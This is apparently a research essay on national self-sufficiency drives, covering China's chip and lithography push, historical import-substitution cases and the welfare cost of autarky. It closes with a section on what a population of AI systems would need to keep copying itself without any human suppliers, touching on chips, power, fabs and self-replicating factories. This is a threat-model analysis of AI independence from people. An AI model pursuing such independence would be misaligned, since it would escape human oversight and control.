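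Some of this demand came from Beijing, though. When President Donald Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip in China, the Chinese government was already encouraging companies to buy domestic chips. By July 2026 it was directly pressing AI companies to do so, according to Liu (2026), in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms*. Nvidia would probably have lost some of its market even without American controls, but Beijing might not have pushed so hard if the supply had never been in doubt.

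In 2021, before the industry-wide controls, IC Insights predicted that fabs in China would make 19.4% of the chips the country used in 2025. TechInsights' figures put the share at 18.4%. Output and the market were both about a fifth smaller than IC Insights had expected, so the share was close to the forecast. This rough comparison suggests that the controls had little effect on China's overall self-sufficiency rate, which makes sense because they were aimed at advanced chips and most of China's output is mature chips.

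With advanced chips, the controls seem to have made Chinese products worse and more expensive while helping their makers sell more of them. The additional sales could eventually reduce both disadvantages, because they pay for research and give engineers more practice. SMIC is licensing its two newest processes to a rival, Hua Hong, and SemiAnalysis reports that the government ordered it to do so. Once other companies can run those processes, sanctions on SMIC alone will matter less.

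## China's attempt to build its own chipmaking machines

SMIC prints Huawei's advanced chips on lithography machines that it bought from the Dutch company ASML before export controls tightened. Those chips count as domestic, although China still depends on foreign equipment to make them. Chinese toolmakers have been trying to end that dependence for more than twenty years. In 2025 they supplied 23% to 35% of the equipment that fabs in China bought, depending on the estimate, but hardly any of the machines that print fine patterns.

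### What the machines do

A fab builds a chip in layers, repeating much the same cycle for each one:

- Deposition machines coat the silicon wafer with a thin film, such as a metal or an insulator.
- Lithography machines project a pattern onto photoresist, a light-sensitive coating on top of the film. A developing fluid then washes away part of the resist.
- Etching machines remove the film wherever the resist has left it bare.
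- Cleaning machines wash off residue, and polishing machines flatten the surface for the next layer.
- Inspection and metrology machines look for faults and measure whether the patterns have the right size and position.

Shim Dae-yong, a former vice president of SK Hynix, told The Korea Herald that lithography is widely considered the hardest of the roughly 800 steps in chipmaking (ANI, *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms*, 2026). It is also where Chinese toolmakers have made the least progress. In 2025, the localization rate was above 40% for etching and deposition, 25% for metrology and 18% for lithography, according to the China Semiconductor Industry Association (van Gerven, *China’s chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment*, 2026). Most of that 18% consisted of machines for older chips and for packaging (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese chipmaking tool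 roadmaps examined*).

Lithography machines are hard to build partly because they combine precision optics, mechanics, electronics, chemistry and software, and a weakness in any of these spoils the pattern. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* counts only three companies that can make one, ASML and the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. In every other step of chipmaking, China has a company that could challenge the leaders.

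Customers probably mattered as much. A toolmaker improves its machines by seeing how they fail in a working fab, so it needs a chipmaker that will put up with the failures. After 2019, American restrictions made Chinese chipmakers willing to do so. An engineer at Naura, China's largest toolmaker, told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers share the data and settings from their best foreign machines so that local firms can tune their own. SMIC and CXMT kept testing domestic equipment even though it caused significant yield losses at both companies.

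YMTC, the flash memory maker, has gone furthest in replacing foreign machines. About half of its equipment came from American suppliers before US restrictions hit it in 2022, and it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese machines, according to TrendForce's *China’s DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The switch is easier for YMTC than it would be for a processor maker, because stacked memory takes a lot of deposition and etching. Some Chinese machines are also good enough to interest buyers who have a choice, such as TSMC, which has begun validating advanced etching machines from the Chinese firm AMEC.

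Chinese chipmakers could still buy lithography machines from ASML, which was a better option for them than helping a local firm. In 2024 they spent 8.9 billion euros at ASML, 41% of its system sales. Stockpiling these machines gave China more time but left Chinese lithography makers without customers.

### Two localization rates

The industry association puts the overall localization rate for 2025 at 35%, up ten percentage points in a year. Yole Group's *China’s semiconductor equipment localization enters a new growth phase* gives 23.2% for the same year, up from 8% in 2021, and projects 39% for 2030. The published summaries do not explain the difference.

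Perhaps the association counts machines and Yole counts money. If Chinese makers sold 35% of the machines but took only 23.2% of the spending, the price $q$ of an average Chinese machine, as a fraction of the average foreign one, would satisfy

$$\frac{0.35\,q}{0.35\,q + 0.65} = 0.232$$

which gives $q \approx 0.56$. That is plausible, because Chinese firms sell so few of the most expensive kinds. One of ASML's immersion lithography machines costs nearly $90 million.

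The two figures may also cover different buyers, since foreign companies run fabs in China too. But even if the association excluded those fabs and they bought no Chinese equipment, they would have to account for a third of all spending to explain the whole gap, and that share seems too high.

A rate of 35% would be hard to reach by value. Lithography accounted for nearly a quarter of the world's spending on chipmaking equipment in 2024. If Chinese fabs spend in that proportion and buy 18% of their lithography equipment at home, they would have to buy about 41% of everything else at home to reach 35% overall. The rates for etching and deposition are somewhere above 40%, but the rate for metrology is far below it. Yole's figure is therefore probably the better guide to spending.

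By Yole's numbers, the rate rose by 3.8 percentage points a year up to 2025 and will rise by 3.2 points a year from then until 2030, when foreign makers would still have about three-fifths of the market.

### The 50% rule

In 2025 the Chinese government began telling chipmakers that at least half of the equipment for any new capacity had to be Chinese. Reuters' *China reportedly mandates 50% domestic equipment rule for chipmakers* (2025) notes that the rule is not publicly documented. Companies seeking state approval to build or expand a fab must show through their procurement tenders that they will meet the threshold. Officials generally reject applications that fall short but make exceptions for advanced production lines where Chinese machines are not ready, according to Modern Diplomacy's *China Mandates 50% Domestic Equipment Rule for Chipmakers to Accelerate Self-Reliance* (2025). The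 government ultimately wants all of the equipment to be Chinese.

The government reportedly also wants a self-sufficiency rate of 70% by 2027 for the machines that make mature chips, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Ramps Up Chip Tool Push, Sets 70% Target by 2027* (2026).

The rule mostly changes purchases of equipment that foreign companies would still have been allowed to supply. It puts much less pressure on fabs to replace foreign lithography machines than the required domestic share suggests. A fab that spends a quarter of its equipment budget on lithography could buy all its lithography machines from ASML, spend another quarter on other foreign equipment, and still comply.

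### How finely light can print

The wavelength of the light limits how closely a lithography machine can print lines. For a single exposure, the smallest possible distance from one line to the next is

$$p_{\min} = \frac{\lambda}{2\,\mathrm{NA}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the wavelength and NA, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the lens can gather and focus. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres. With air between the lens and the wafer, NA cannot exceed 1 and in practice reaches about 0.93, so the lines have to be at least 104 nanometres apart. An immersion DUV machine keeps a thin layer of very pure water in that gap. Water lets the lens focus a wider cone, raising NA to 1.35 and bringing the limit down to about 71 nanometres.

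Chipmakers get below 71 nanometres with multiple patterning. In one version, the machine prints half of the lines, and then a second exposure puts the other half in the spaces between them. Another version needs only one exposure for the lines:

1. The machine prints lines 128 nanometres apart, the spacing SMIC appears to have used for Huawei's newest phone processor.
2. A deposition machine coats the lines, and an etching machine removes the coating from the flat surfaces but leaves it on the sides of each line.
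3. The fab dissolves the original lines. Two thin walls remain where each line stood, so the spacing is now 64 nanometres.
4. The fab repeats the coating and etching, using the walls as the lines, and gets a spacing of 32 nanometres.

Additional exposures then trim the lines to length. The method suits China fairly well because it shifts work from lithography to deposition and etching, but the exposures have to line up. ASML's best immersion machines keep the alignment error, known as overlay, to about 2.5 nanometres.

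EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With an NA of 0.33, the limit is about 20 nanometres, so an EUV machine could print SMIC's 32-nanometre lines in one exposure. Making and steering this light is extremely difficult. A laser hits 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma at about 200,000°C that gives off the light. Glass and air absorb EUV, so the machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. The mirrors direct the light to the mask, which carries the pattern, and then focus the reflected pattern onto the wafer. The machine costs more than $200 million.

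### SMEE and Aishengna

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has been China's main lithography company since 2002. The government's 2015 roadmap set targets for Chinese makers to reach 50% localization for 90-nanometre lithography machines before 2020, make immersion DUV machines before 2025 and make EUV equipment before 2030, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. SMEE had a 90-nanometre prototype in 2011. AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*, published in June 2026, finds that SMEE has sold practically none of these machines, whereas Tom's Hardware describes the model as in mass production by May 2025. One equipment executive told Nikkei Asia about seeing an SMEE machine that still did not work properly after a year in a customer's fab.

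A government contract from December 2025 is a better guide to what SMEE could reliably deliver. Under it, the government paid about $16 million for a machine with an overlay of 15 nanometres. If SMIC's 32-nanometre lines were misaligned by that much, each would land almost halfway to its neighbour. SMEE has since moved an immersion machine into verification. In November 2026 it claimed that over 90% of the key components in its machines for wafer production were Chinese and that these machines were entering volume production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026).

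Yuliangsheng, a company linked to Huawei, moved faster. It was founded around 2022, and SMIC was testing its immersion machine by September 2025. The state has since put teams from both companies into Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology, which two state-owned shareholders set up in 2023 with 7 billion yuan of registered capital. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reports that Aishengna has begun what its source called mass production, with about five machines planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. The buyers are SMIC, Hua Hong and CXMT.

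Five machines are about 4% of the 130 immersion systems that ASML expects to ship in 2026. Twenty would be about 12% of ASML's output in 2027 if ASML expands by 30% as planned. China imported about 180 DUV machines of all kinds between 2021 and 2024, and Aishengna would need nine years to build that many at 20 a year.

By 30 July the company had delivered the first five machines and fabs had started validating them, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). No test results seem to have come out since. In August Tom's Hardware found no published figures for overlay or throughput (wafers processed per hour). ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour.

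Shim expects the tests to take at least two to three years. SK Hynix needed that long to get meaningful yields from ASML's immersion machines, which other chipmakers could also buy and which came with ASML's support. He thinks the Chinese machine might at first give yields of 10 to 20% on advanced chips, while profitable production generally needs about 90%. Another Korean expert, Kim Hyung-jun, points out that the machine has a single wafer stage. ASML's machines have two, so they can measure one wafer while printing another.

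A month before the news, the AI Futures Project had forecast that Chinese immersion lithography machines would be making 7-nanometre chips in large commercial volumes in the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) contrasted this forecast with machines shipping the same year, but those five machines are a long way from meeting it. They can print 28-nanometre chips in a single exposure, and they still have to pass their tests. The forecasters had also taken account of Yuliangsheng's plan to start mass production in 2027, so the news put China ahead of the expected schedule by about a year at most.

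### The Shenzhen prototype

A team in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025. Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025) relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project. They said the machine produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wants working chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic.

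ASML's largest EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. The Shenzhen team tried and failed to match that size, then made its machine many times larger to get more power. The machine fills most of a factory floor.

The team included former ASML engineers, many of them Chinese-born and recently retired, and the two sources thought reverse-engineering the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. China had been recruiting chip experts abroad since 2019 with signing bonuses that started at 3 to 5 million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000) and help with buying a home. One veteran engineer received an identity card in a false name along with the bonus, then recognized former colleagues inside who were also using false names. ASML makes its staff sign confidentiality agreements but has trouble enforcing them across borders. It won an $845 million judgment against a former engineer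 in 2019, but the engineer declared bankruptcy and kept working in Beijing.

Recruiting is the most direct way to get tacit knowledge. In a 2021 survey of seven semiconductor experts, skilled people ranked as China's most important bottleneck in chipmaking equipment, about as important as investment, blueprints and machines to inspect combined. SMIC rose partly through the engineers who came with Liang Mong Song, now its co-chief executive, who had worked at TSMC and Samsung.

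The project salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others on second-hand markets, sometimes through chains of companies that hid the final customer. The prototype reportedly contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon.

About 100 recent graduates take apart components from EUV and DUV machines and try to put them back together. Those who succeed get a bonus. A camera over each desk films the work, which should preserve some of the workers' tacit knowledge, such as the order of the steps and small adjustments. The films cannot show how the original maker produced the parts. The Putilov works had the same problem with the Fordson tractor.

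Hiring from ASML has a similar limit. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told Nikkei Asia that the people who work on the light source mostly have no idea how the optics work. The German company Zeiss makes ASML's mirrors, so recruiting ASML's staff would not bring in the people who know how to polish them. The prototype's performance fits this pattern. It lags mainly because of its optics, but it does produce light, a field in which ASML has its own specialists. One of them, ASML's former head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai.

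### Mirrors, light and photoresist

A Chinese state institute in Changchun got EUV light into the prototype's optical system, but the optics still need a lot of refinement. Zeiss and ASML spent 25 years working on the optics for ASML's newest EUV machines, and one set takes a year to make.

China's EUV light sources are also too weak. In October 2026 the Shanghai startup Langdao Silex showed one that it said was 90% Chinese by components. *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) puts its output at 15 watts, while ASML's production machines deliver around 600, so each exposure takes about forty times as long. A group in Harbin has reached about 100 watts. Langdao Silex promises a commercial product in three to five years, but according to *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026), Korean experts doubt that China can build a viable EUV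 machine within ten. They suspect that such announcements are partly meant to attract funding and to persuade Washington that its controls are pointless.

A more immediate problem for Aishengna's DUV machines is that some critical parts come from Japan. Late deliveries from suppliers have limited production to about five machines this year, and Japan could restrict the parts altogether.

Photoresist may be the easiest of these imports to overlook. Chinese firms supply less than 1% of the resist for the main kinds of DUV machine and have barely started on resist for EUV. Most of the supply is Japanese. Fabs use resist on every wafer, and it usually keeps for only months, so a stockpile would not last long. If Japan stopped selling it, even a wholly Chinese lithography machine would soon be unusable.

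The installed ASML machines are vulnerable too, because they need servicing. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, is meant to stop foreign companies from servicing the machines at SMIC and four other Chinese firms. Chinese fabs have prepared by hiring independent engineers and buying parts on the grey market, much as Russian airlines did for their Airbuses. If foreign servicing ended, the fabs would probably keep many machines running for years, but with more faults and lower yields.

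### How much faster is a follower?

Jeff Koch, a SemiAnalysis analyst who used to work at ASML, has no doubt that China will eventually build an EUV light source that is powerful and reliable enough, because commercial EUV already exists and the Chinese "aren't starting from zero." Engineers in Shenzhen know that ASML tried to make its light from xenon before switching to tin, so they don't have to repeat that work. Money is also less of a worry than it was for ASML's suppliers, who had to invest for years without knowing whether EUV would ever sell.

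In 2025 the Shenzhen team reached the stage ASML had reached in 2001, a working prototype. ASML sent its first sample machines to customers in 2006, but they did not make commercial chips with the technology until 2019, 18 years after the prototype. Some of those years were spent on wrong turns that China can avoid. Many were spent making the machine reliable and fast enough to be profitable, with engineers from TSMC and other chipmakers running wafers through it and reporting what broke. Knowing that the method works will save China much less time on that work than on avoiding wrong turns.

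| Milestone | ASML and its customers | China |
|---|---|---|
| First immersion DUV machine in a customer's fab | 2004 | 2025, for testing |
| 7-nanometre chips in volume on immersion DUV | 2018 | 2032 to 2038 on Chinese machines (forecast) |
| EUV prototype | 2001 | 2025 |
| First chips from EUV | 2019, commercial | 2028 (official target) or 2030 (insiders), on the prototype |
| 5-nanometre chips in volume on EUV | 2020 | 2037 to 2044 (forecast) |

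The AI Futures Project's forecasts start from a Chinese milestone, such as SMEE's founding or the 2025 prototypes, and add the time that ASML and its customers needed. The official target and the insiders' date look far more optimistic, but they are for producing any working chips, so they and the forecasts could both be right.

China's record in DUV is mixed evidence on whether followers move faster than pioneers. The first DUV machine went to fabs for research in 1988, and ASML shipped an immersion machine 16 years later. SMEE set out to build DUV machines in 2002, and the first known test of a Chinese immersion machine in a fab came 23 years later. For most of that time China was slower than the pioneers, even though it had their example. But Yuliangsheng needed only about three years, with staff and technical help from SMEE, support from Huawei and a customer that could no longer buy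 the ASML machines it wanted. The pioneers' example seems to have helped China very little until those advantages made it far more useful.

That suggests somewhat earlier dates than ASML's history alone would. The bank UBS expects Chinese immersion machines to be in high-volume production within two to five years (2028 to 2031), but does not expect EUV within a decade. Its analysts compare China's present abilities to ASML's in about 2004, while the Financial Times matched Yuliangsheng's machine to an ASML model from 2008. Those comparisons put China's machines around 20 years behind the frontier. Its chips are much less far behind because SMIC has been using ASML's machines.

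The main reason for caution is that few machines are in use. Toolmakers learn from the wafers their machines process, and five machines spread over three chipmakers will not process many. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University, recalls that a Chinese DUV machine caused excitement a few years ago, but he has still not heard of it being used in mass production. The 50% rule and the state's willingness to cover losses could bring more machines into use sooner than a normal market would.

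AI might also speed up development. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, which coding agents can already help to write, and better simulations could replace some experiments. The AI Futures Project treats the size of this effect as one of its largest uncertainties. Manufacturers would still have to polish the mirrors and run a new machine for thousands of wafers to learn how often it fails.

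## Capital, time and skill across the cases

China's lithography drive is the slowest in the table below. It began in 2002, and in 2026 Chinese fabs were still testing its first immersion machines. In the United States, factories replaced most of the country's natural rubber in under three years.

Years run from the government's decision, except for Brazilian and Mexican capital goods, where they run from the first year of import data. A zero means production started before the drive. Percentages in the majority column are the share made domestically in the latest year with data. A blank cell means there is no reliable figure.

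| Drive | Trigger | Knowledge at the start | Capital | Years to first output | Years to majority supply | Price premium | Frontier lag in years | Imports that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet tractors, 1927 | Planned industrialization | Faulty copies of a Ford tractor | $18m of imports for the first plant | 3 | at most 6 | | | Metals, new designs |
| German fuel, 1936 | Preparation for war | A full-sized plant, nine years old | 1,150m marks (planned) | 0 | not by 1943 (37%) | several-fold | | Crude oil |
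| US rubber, 1941 | Japanese conquests | German recipe, American plant designs | $700m | under 1 | 2–3 | | | Natural rubber for heavy tyres |
| Brazilian capital goods, 1949 | Dollar shortage | | | | at most 6 | 28% (small truck) | | Parts, materials |
| Mexican capital goods, 1950 | Dollar shortage | | | | not by 1965 (40%) | 43% (road roller) | | Machines, parts |
| Soviet ES computers, 1967 | Incompatible models, little software | Own computers, few chips | 10bn rubles (estimate) | 5–6 | | about 400% | 6–8 | Designs, software, chipmaking equipment |
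| South Korean heavy industry, 1973 | Fear of US withdrawal | A decade of export manufacturing | | | | | | Machines, designs |
| Brazilian small computers, 1977 | Industrial policy | | | | | 70–100% | 3 to over 5 | Intel chips |
| Chinese immersion lithography, 2002 | Industrial policy, later US controls | Very little | | none in regular use after 24 | not by 2026 | | about 20 | Japanese parts, photoresist |
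| Chinese chips, 2014 | Industrial policy, later US controls | Fabs for older chips | over $150bn of public money | 0 | not by 2025 (about 18%, by factory location) | | about 3 (phone processors) | Lithography machines, fast memory |
| Russian airliners, 2022 | Sanctions | An old aircraft industry, engines in development | 866bn roubles (assigned) | none to airlines after 4 | not by 2026 | | | Foreign jets and parts |

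The capital column is the least reliable because it mixes money spent with money planned, and because the Soviet tractor figure excludes domestic purchases. Domestic producers clearly came to supply most of the market in only three drives: Soviet tractors, American rubber and Brazilian capital goods.

### What made some drives faster

Money explains little of the difference in speed. Imported equipment for the three big Soviet tractor plants cost about as much as the country spent on foreign tractors in 1931 alone. China's public support for chips is worth about ten months of its chip use at the 2025 rate. Relative to the size of each industry, the two sums are similar, even though the Soviet figure is incomplete. Yet Soviet tractor imports had almost stopped within six years, while China was still buying most of its chips abroad after eleven. A lack of money can still delay a drive, as it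 did with American synthetic rubber before Pearl Harbor.

Urgency alone does not explain the differences in speed either. In 1942 the United States had just lost its main rubber suppliers, and within three years it was making most of its own rubber. In 2022 Russia had just lost its main airliner suppliers, and after four years it had delivered no airliners under its replacement programme. Huawei lost TSMC as its chip manufacturer in 2020 and had a new flagship processor, made by SMIC, in just under three years. American companies already had the chemistry for synthetic rubber, and SMIC already had ASML's machines, whereas Russia still had to finish and certify its engines.

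Prior knowledge looks more like a requirement, though a country can sometimes buy it. The Soviet Union began with almost none and hired Americans. Germany already had a working plant but still fell short because it lacked steel and labour. No drive in the table reached majority supply without either knowledge at home or a willing foreign seller, and Chinese lithography had neither for most of its history. The table also understates the time taken by drives that inherited their knowledge. The figure for German synthetic fuel would be about fourteen years instead of zero if it were counted from Bergius's first experiments.

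The factor that best fits the results is whether the foreign product was still improving. In the three clear successes, the product changed slowly enough for a ten-year-old design to remain useful. The drives for computers, chips and lithography machines all ended up years behind, and no reliable figure shows that any of them met most domestic demand. There are exceptions to this pattern, since Germany and Mexico fell short even with slow-changing goods. The flash memory maker YMTC has also reached the frontier of a fast-changing product, though it relied heavily on foreign machines to do so.

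The products that improve fastest also tend to be the hardest to make, so the table cannot separate the two causes. Russia's Tu-214, an old design that its factory still barely manages to produce, is some evidence that difficulty matters by itself. Because the table has only three clear successes, many other explanations would also fit it. It is more useful for ruling out simple rules, such as the idea that enough money makes replacement fast.

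### Where the dependence went

The American synthetic rubber program came closest to ending dependence on foreign suppliers. Its supply chain was short and already lay within the country, which had abundant petroleum and grain alcohol for the plants and firms that could build them. Germany's rubber drive did nearly as well until bombers hit the plant that supplied its hydrogen.

Most of the other drives that produced anything shifted the country's dependence from foreign products to the foreign parts and machines used to make them. When Brazil began making its own trucks, and later its own computers, it still imported truck parts and Intel's chips. China makes more of its own chips, but it makes them on Dutch machines, and the Chinese machines that might replace those contain Japanese parts. The Soviet Union stopped importing tractors, but a generation later it was again buying foreign designs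 and whole factories for other industries. German fuel plants reduced oil imports without ending them, and Russia's airlines still depend on the jets they had in 2022.

Every successful drive relied on foreign technology, equipment or expertise. Soviet tractors were built to American designs, and American synthetic rubber used German chemistry. Foreign carmakers set up much of Brazil's vehicle industry, and South Korea's steelworks and shipyards imported their equipment. SMIC learned partly from engineers who had worked at TSMC and Samsung. Germany's synthetic fuel drive probably used the most domestic technology of any in the table, but its best aviation petrol still needed an American additive.

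The kind of help mattered too. The Putilov works had a tractor to copy, and the Yerevan memory factory had complete equipment and documentation, but both did much worse than the Stalingrad works, which had foreign engineers on site and staff who trained abroad. These are only three factories, and Yerevan's main problem was impure metal, but they suggest that people learn tacit knowledge best from others who already have it.

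### The cost of closing a whole economy

All of these countries went on importing other things while they replaced one product. Autarky would take away those imports as well, and trade economists have a simple formula for what that would cost. Let $\lambda$ be the share of a country's spending that goes on domestic goods and $\alpha$ the share of inputs in production costs. The trade elasticity $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which spending on foreign goods falls, relative to spending on domestic ones, when trade costs rise by 1%. The share of real income that the country would lose by closing to trade is

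$$G = 1 - \lambda^{1/(\varepsilon(1-\alpha))}$$

Suppose a country spends 90% of its money on domestic goods and the trade elasticity is 5. If production uses no intermediate inputs ($\alpha = 0$), closing to trade costs 2.1% of income. If these inputs make up half of costs, the loss is 4.1%, because more expensive foreign parts also raise the price of domestic goods. With the same input share, the loss rises to 19% if buyers find foreign goods hard to replace and the elasticity is 1.

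More detailed versions give very different answers for the same countries. These estimates use data for 2008:

| Income lost in autarky | One kind of good | Many industries | With traded inputs | With economies of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8% | 4.4% | 8.3% | 10.3% |
| Japan | 1.7% | 1.4% | 4.6% | 32.7% |
| China | 2.6% | 4.0% | 11.5% | 77.9% |
| Hungary | 8.1% | 29.8% | 53.5% | 91.0% |
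| Russia | 2.4% | 18.0% | 35.9% | −7.1% |
| Average of 33 countries and the rest of the world | 4.4% | 15.3% | 26.9% | 40.0% |

Dividing the economy into separate industries raises most of the estimated losses, because a country may be able to do without foreign shoes but not without foreign medicines. These versions assume that people spend a fixed share of their income on each kind of good, so if a country cannot make one of them at any price, its loss becomes total. In the last column, Russia gains from autarky. It exports mostly goods with weak economies of scale and imports goods with strong ones, so in the model closing the border leads it to build industries with strong economies of scale. This is an old argument for protection, but the model leaves out delays like those Russia's aircraft makers have had. For the last column, the economists also had to simplify the data on inputs,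 because the model gave no finite answer with the real data.

The formula is useful for comparing countries and for showing how much depends on inputs. It compares two settled states, one with trade and one without, and leaves out the years in between. Its elasticity comes from how buyers respond to price changes while trade is open, which is weak evidence about what they would do without imports.

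In one of history's few real trade closures, the United States banned its ships from sailing to foreign ports in December 1807, hoping to make Britain stop seizing them. The embargo lasted 14 months. Irwin (2005), in *The Welfare Cost of Autarky*, used monthly prices to estimate what it cost. Import prices rose by about a third, and the prices of exports such as cotton and flour fell by 27%. At those prices, the imports of 1807 would have cost $113 million and the exports that paid for them would have earned $66 million, a gap of $47 million. After subtracting customs revenue, a small net transfer from abroad and an allowance for farmers, workshops and buyers adjusting to the new prices, Irwin estimated a loss of $33 million, or about 5% of national income, with a plausible range of 4 to 6%. A later calculation with a trade formula gives 3 to 8%.

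This evidence is strong because the closure actually happened and left price records. But goods bought before the ban kept arriving for months, and the closure was too short for anyone to build an industry. One index shows almost no change in the output of factories that competed with imports, though it leaves out blacksmiths and household weavers. Over a longer closure, new factories might have reduced the loss, or the lack of foreign machines and ideas might have increased it. The United States in 1808 was also a farming country that could feed itself.

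Gaza lost more during the blockade of 2007 to 2010. Etkes and Zimring (2015), in *When trade stops*, compared household spending there with the West Bank's and found that welfare fell by 14 to 27%. Workers moved from manufacturing into services, the opposite of what an import-substituting government wants, and productivity fell. The comparison cannot completely separate the effects of the blockade from those of the fighting in the same years, and Gaza is an extreme case because it is so small.

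### North Korea

North Korea has made the longest modern attempt at self-reliance, though it never planned to do without trade. In 1956 its leader, Kim Il Sung, suggested making 60 to 70% of industrial products at home, according to KDI, a South Korean research institute. The government developed machinery, metals and power before consumer goods, the reverse of the order in Latin America. *Success and Failure of North Korean Development Strategy* (Nakagawa, 2020) lists dozens of factories that the Soviet Union, China and Eastern Europe helped build, including steelworks, machine-tool plants and an aspirin factory. North Korea itself counted about $550 million in grants from these countries after the Korean War.

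Under this strategy, North Korea soon ran short of foreign currency, as Latin American countries had. In the early 1970s it bought Western and Japanese factory equipment on credit, and then the price of its metal exports collapsed. By 1975 it owed capitalist countries $1.24 billion. In 1983 and 1984 it stopped paying even the interest, which left it dependent on its socialist partners.

In 1983 North Korea's statistics bureau announced that the country was 98% self-sufficient in machinery and 70% in raw materials and fuels, but the Soviet Union supplied much of its oil at below-market prices. In November 1990 the two countries agreed to switch their trade to hard currency. Their trade fell by about two-thirds in a year, and the Soviet oil stopped. Shortages of fuel and fertilizer cut harvests, and floods made matters worse from 1995. Koen and Beom (2020), in *North Korea*, report an estimate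 by South Korea's central bank that the economy shrank by around 30% between 1990 and 1998. At least several hundred thousand people died of hunger or related illness.

That 30% is a poor measure of what self-reliance cost, because some former Soviet states without such a policy shrank by similar amounts. The timing is also uncertain, since United Nations figures cited by Nakagawa show output holding steady until 1993 and then halving by 1996. Some estimates put North Korea ahead of the South in the mid-1960s, but in 2025 its income per head was 3.6% of the South's, according to The Korea Times (2026). That gap is a poor measure too, because central planning, sanctions and an enormous army must explain much of it. Military spending alone averaged 23% of output from 2010 to 2016, by one estimate.

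Decades of effort did not remove North Korea's need for foreign suppliers. Trade figures in NK Insider's *North Korea posts third straight year of 3% growth* imply imports of about $2.7 billion in 2025, or 8% of national income. That share is small, but nearly all of it comes from China, which accounted for 98% of official trade in 2024, according to Jones in *Arms Sales to Russia and Trade With China Drive North Korea's Economic Recovery*. During the Cold War, by contrast, the country had two patrons and could play them against each other.

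Jihee Kim and colleagues estimate that recent UN sanctions cut North Korea's real income by 15.3% and its manufacturing output by 12.9%. The simplest version of the trade formula, with an elasticity of 5, would put the income loss from ending all trade at only 3.4%, even if imports had been twice their present share of income. Both figures come from models, but the team's model includes sanctions on the parts and materials that factories use, which are probably the hardest imports for a poor country with few other suppliers to replace.

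### How the sample misleads

Governments choose which goods to replace, and their choices bias the evidence in both directions. They prefer goods they think their country can make, so the average product would probably take longer to replace than the successful drives suggest. But private firms often replace the easiest imports without any national campaign, which leaves the harder ones for governments. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

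Failures also leave fewer records. A ministry will publicize a factory that opens but say little about one it abandoned. Much of what outsiders know about the failings of Soviet computing comes from the CIA. There may be many smaller drives that no rival government thought worth studying.

In wartime, a blockade can raise a country's self-sufficiency rate even if domestic production doesn't grow. A country that makes 10 tyres and imports 90 is 10% self-sufficient, and if the imports stop, it is 100% self-sufficient with the same 10 tyres. The rise in American self-sufficiency in rubber came from higher production, but the German rise in fuel came partly from civilians driving less.

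Official figures usually overstate a government's success, as Rozengolts's claims about Soviet machinery and the North Korean figure of 98% probably did. Foreign estimates can understate it when the companies or officials who produce them stand to gain.

Most of the drives in the table took place in large economies, where a new factory could sell to many customers without exporting. In every version of the trade models, the cost of autarky is far higher for Hungary than for the United States. A small country would probably need more time and money than these cases suggest, and would be left with more imports.

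## What AI systems would need to survive without human suppliers

The countries in these cases lost some of their imports but kept their own workers, whereas AI systems without human suppliers would have neither imports nor human workers. In January 2026, Cotra defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power plants, factories and robots that support them, that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. AI systems that could run power-plant robots would not meet this definition if people were still doing the work, because the systems might lose power before they could build the robots they needed.

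### From the power supply to the quartz mine

Without people, electricity would probably fail first. Power stations need fuel, operators and repairs, and a grid has many parts that break. Solar panels would keep generating power for years, but the equipment connecting them to a data centre would not last without maintenance. Inside the data centre, robots would have to keep the cooling running and replace failed parts.

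AI chips last about five to seven years, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. At that rate, 14 to 20% of them need replacing every year, compared with 2 to 3% of a normal airline fleet. An owner who couldn't buy new chips would probably run old ones for longer, but AI systems could not keep running on their existing chips for nearly as long as Russia's airlines have kept flying their existing planes. More efficient software could fit more copies of an AI system onto the same chips, but Cotra expects those gains to run out eventually.

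To make new chips, the AI systems would need mines for high-purity quartz, plants that turn it into silicon wafers, and fabs. The fabs would need fresh photoresist every few months and, for the most advanced chips, ASML's lithography machines. Each of those suppliers has suppliers of its own, and trucks and ships carry goods between them. The robots doing this work would also need factories and spare parts.

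Cotra guesses that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track how that number changes.

### Closure

*Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) describes a NASA team's design, from the summer of 1980, for a factory on the Moon that might build copies of itself. The factory starts with 100 tons of machinery, which produces its own weight in new machinery every year. The team's main problem was closure, the extent to which a production system can supply what it needs to copy itself. A fully closed factory makes all its own parts and materials, generates its own energy and controls its own operations.

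Closing one gap can open others, because a machine that makes a missing part has parts of its own. Suppose a factory lacks $n$ kinds of part, and making each kind requires on average $m$ further kinds that it also lacks. The total number of kinds it has to add is

$$n + nm + nm^2 + \dots = \frac{n}{1-m} \quad \text{if } m < 1$$

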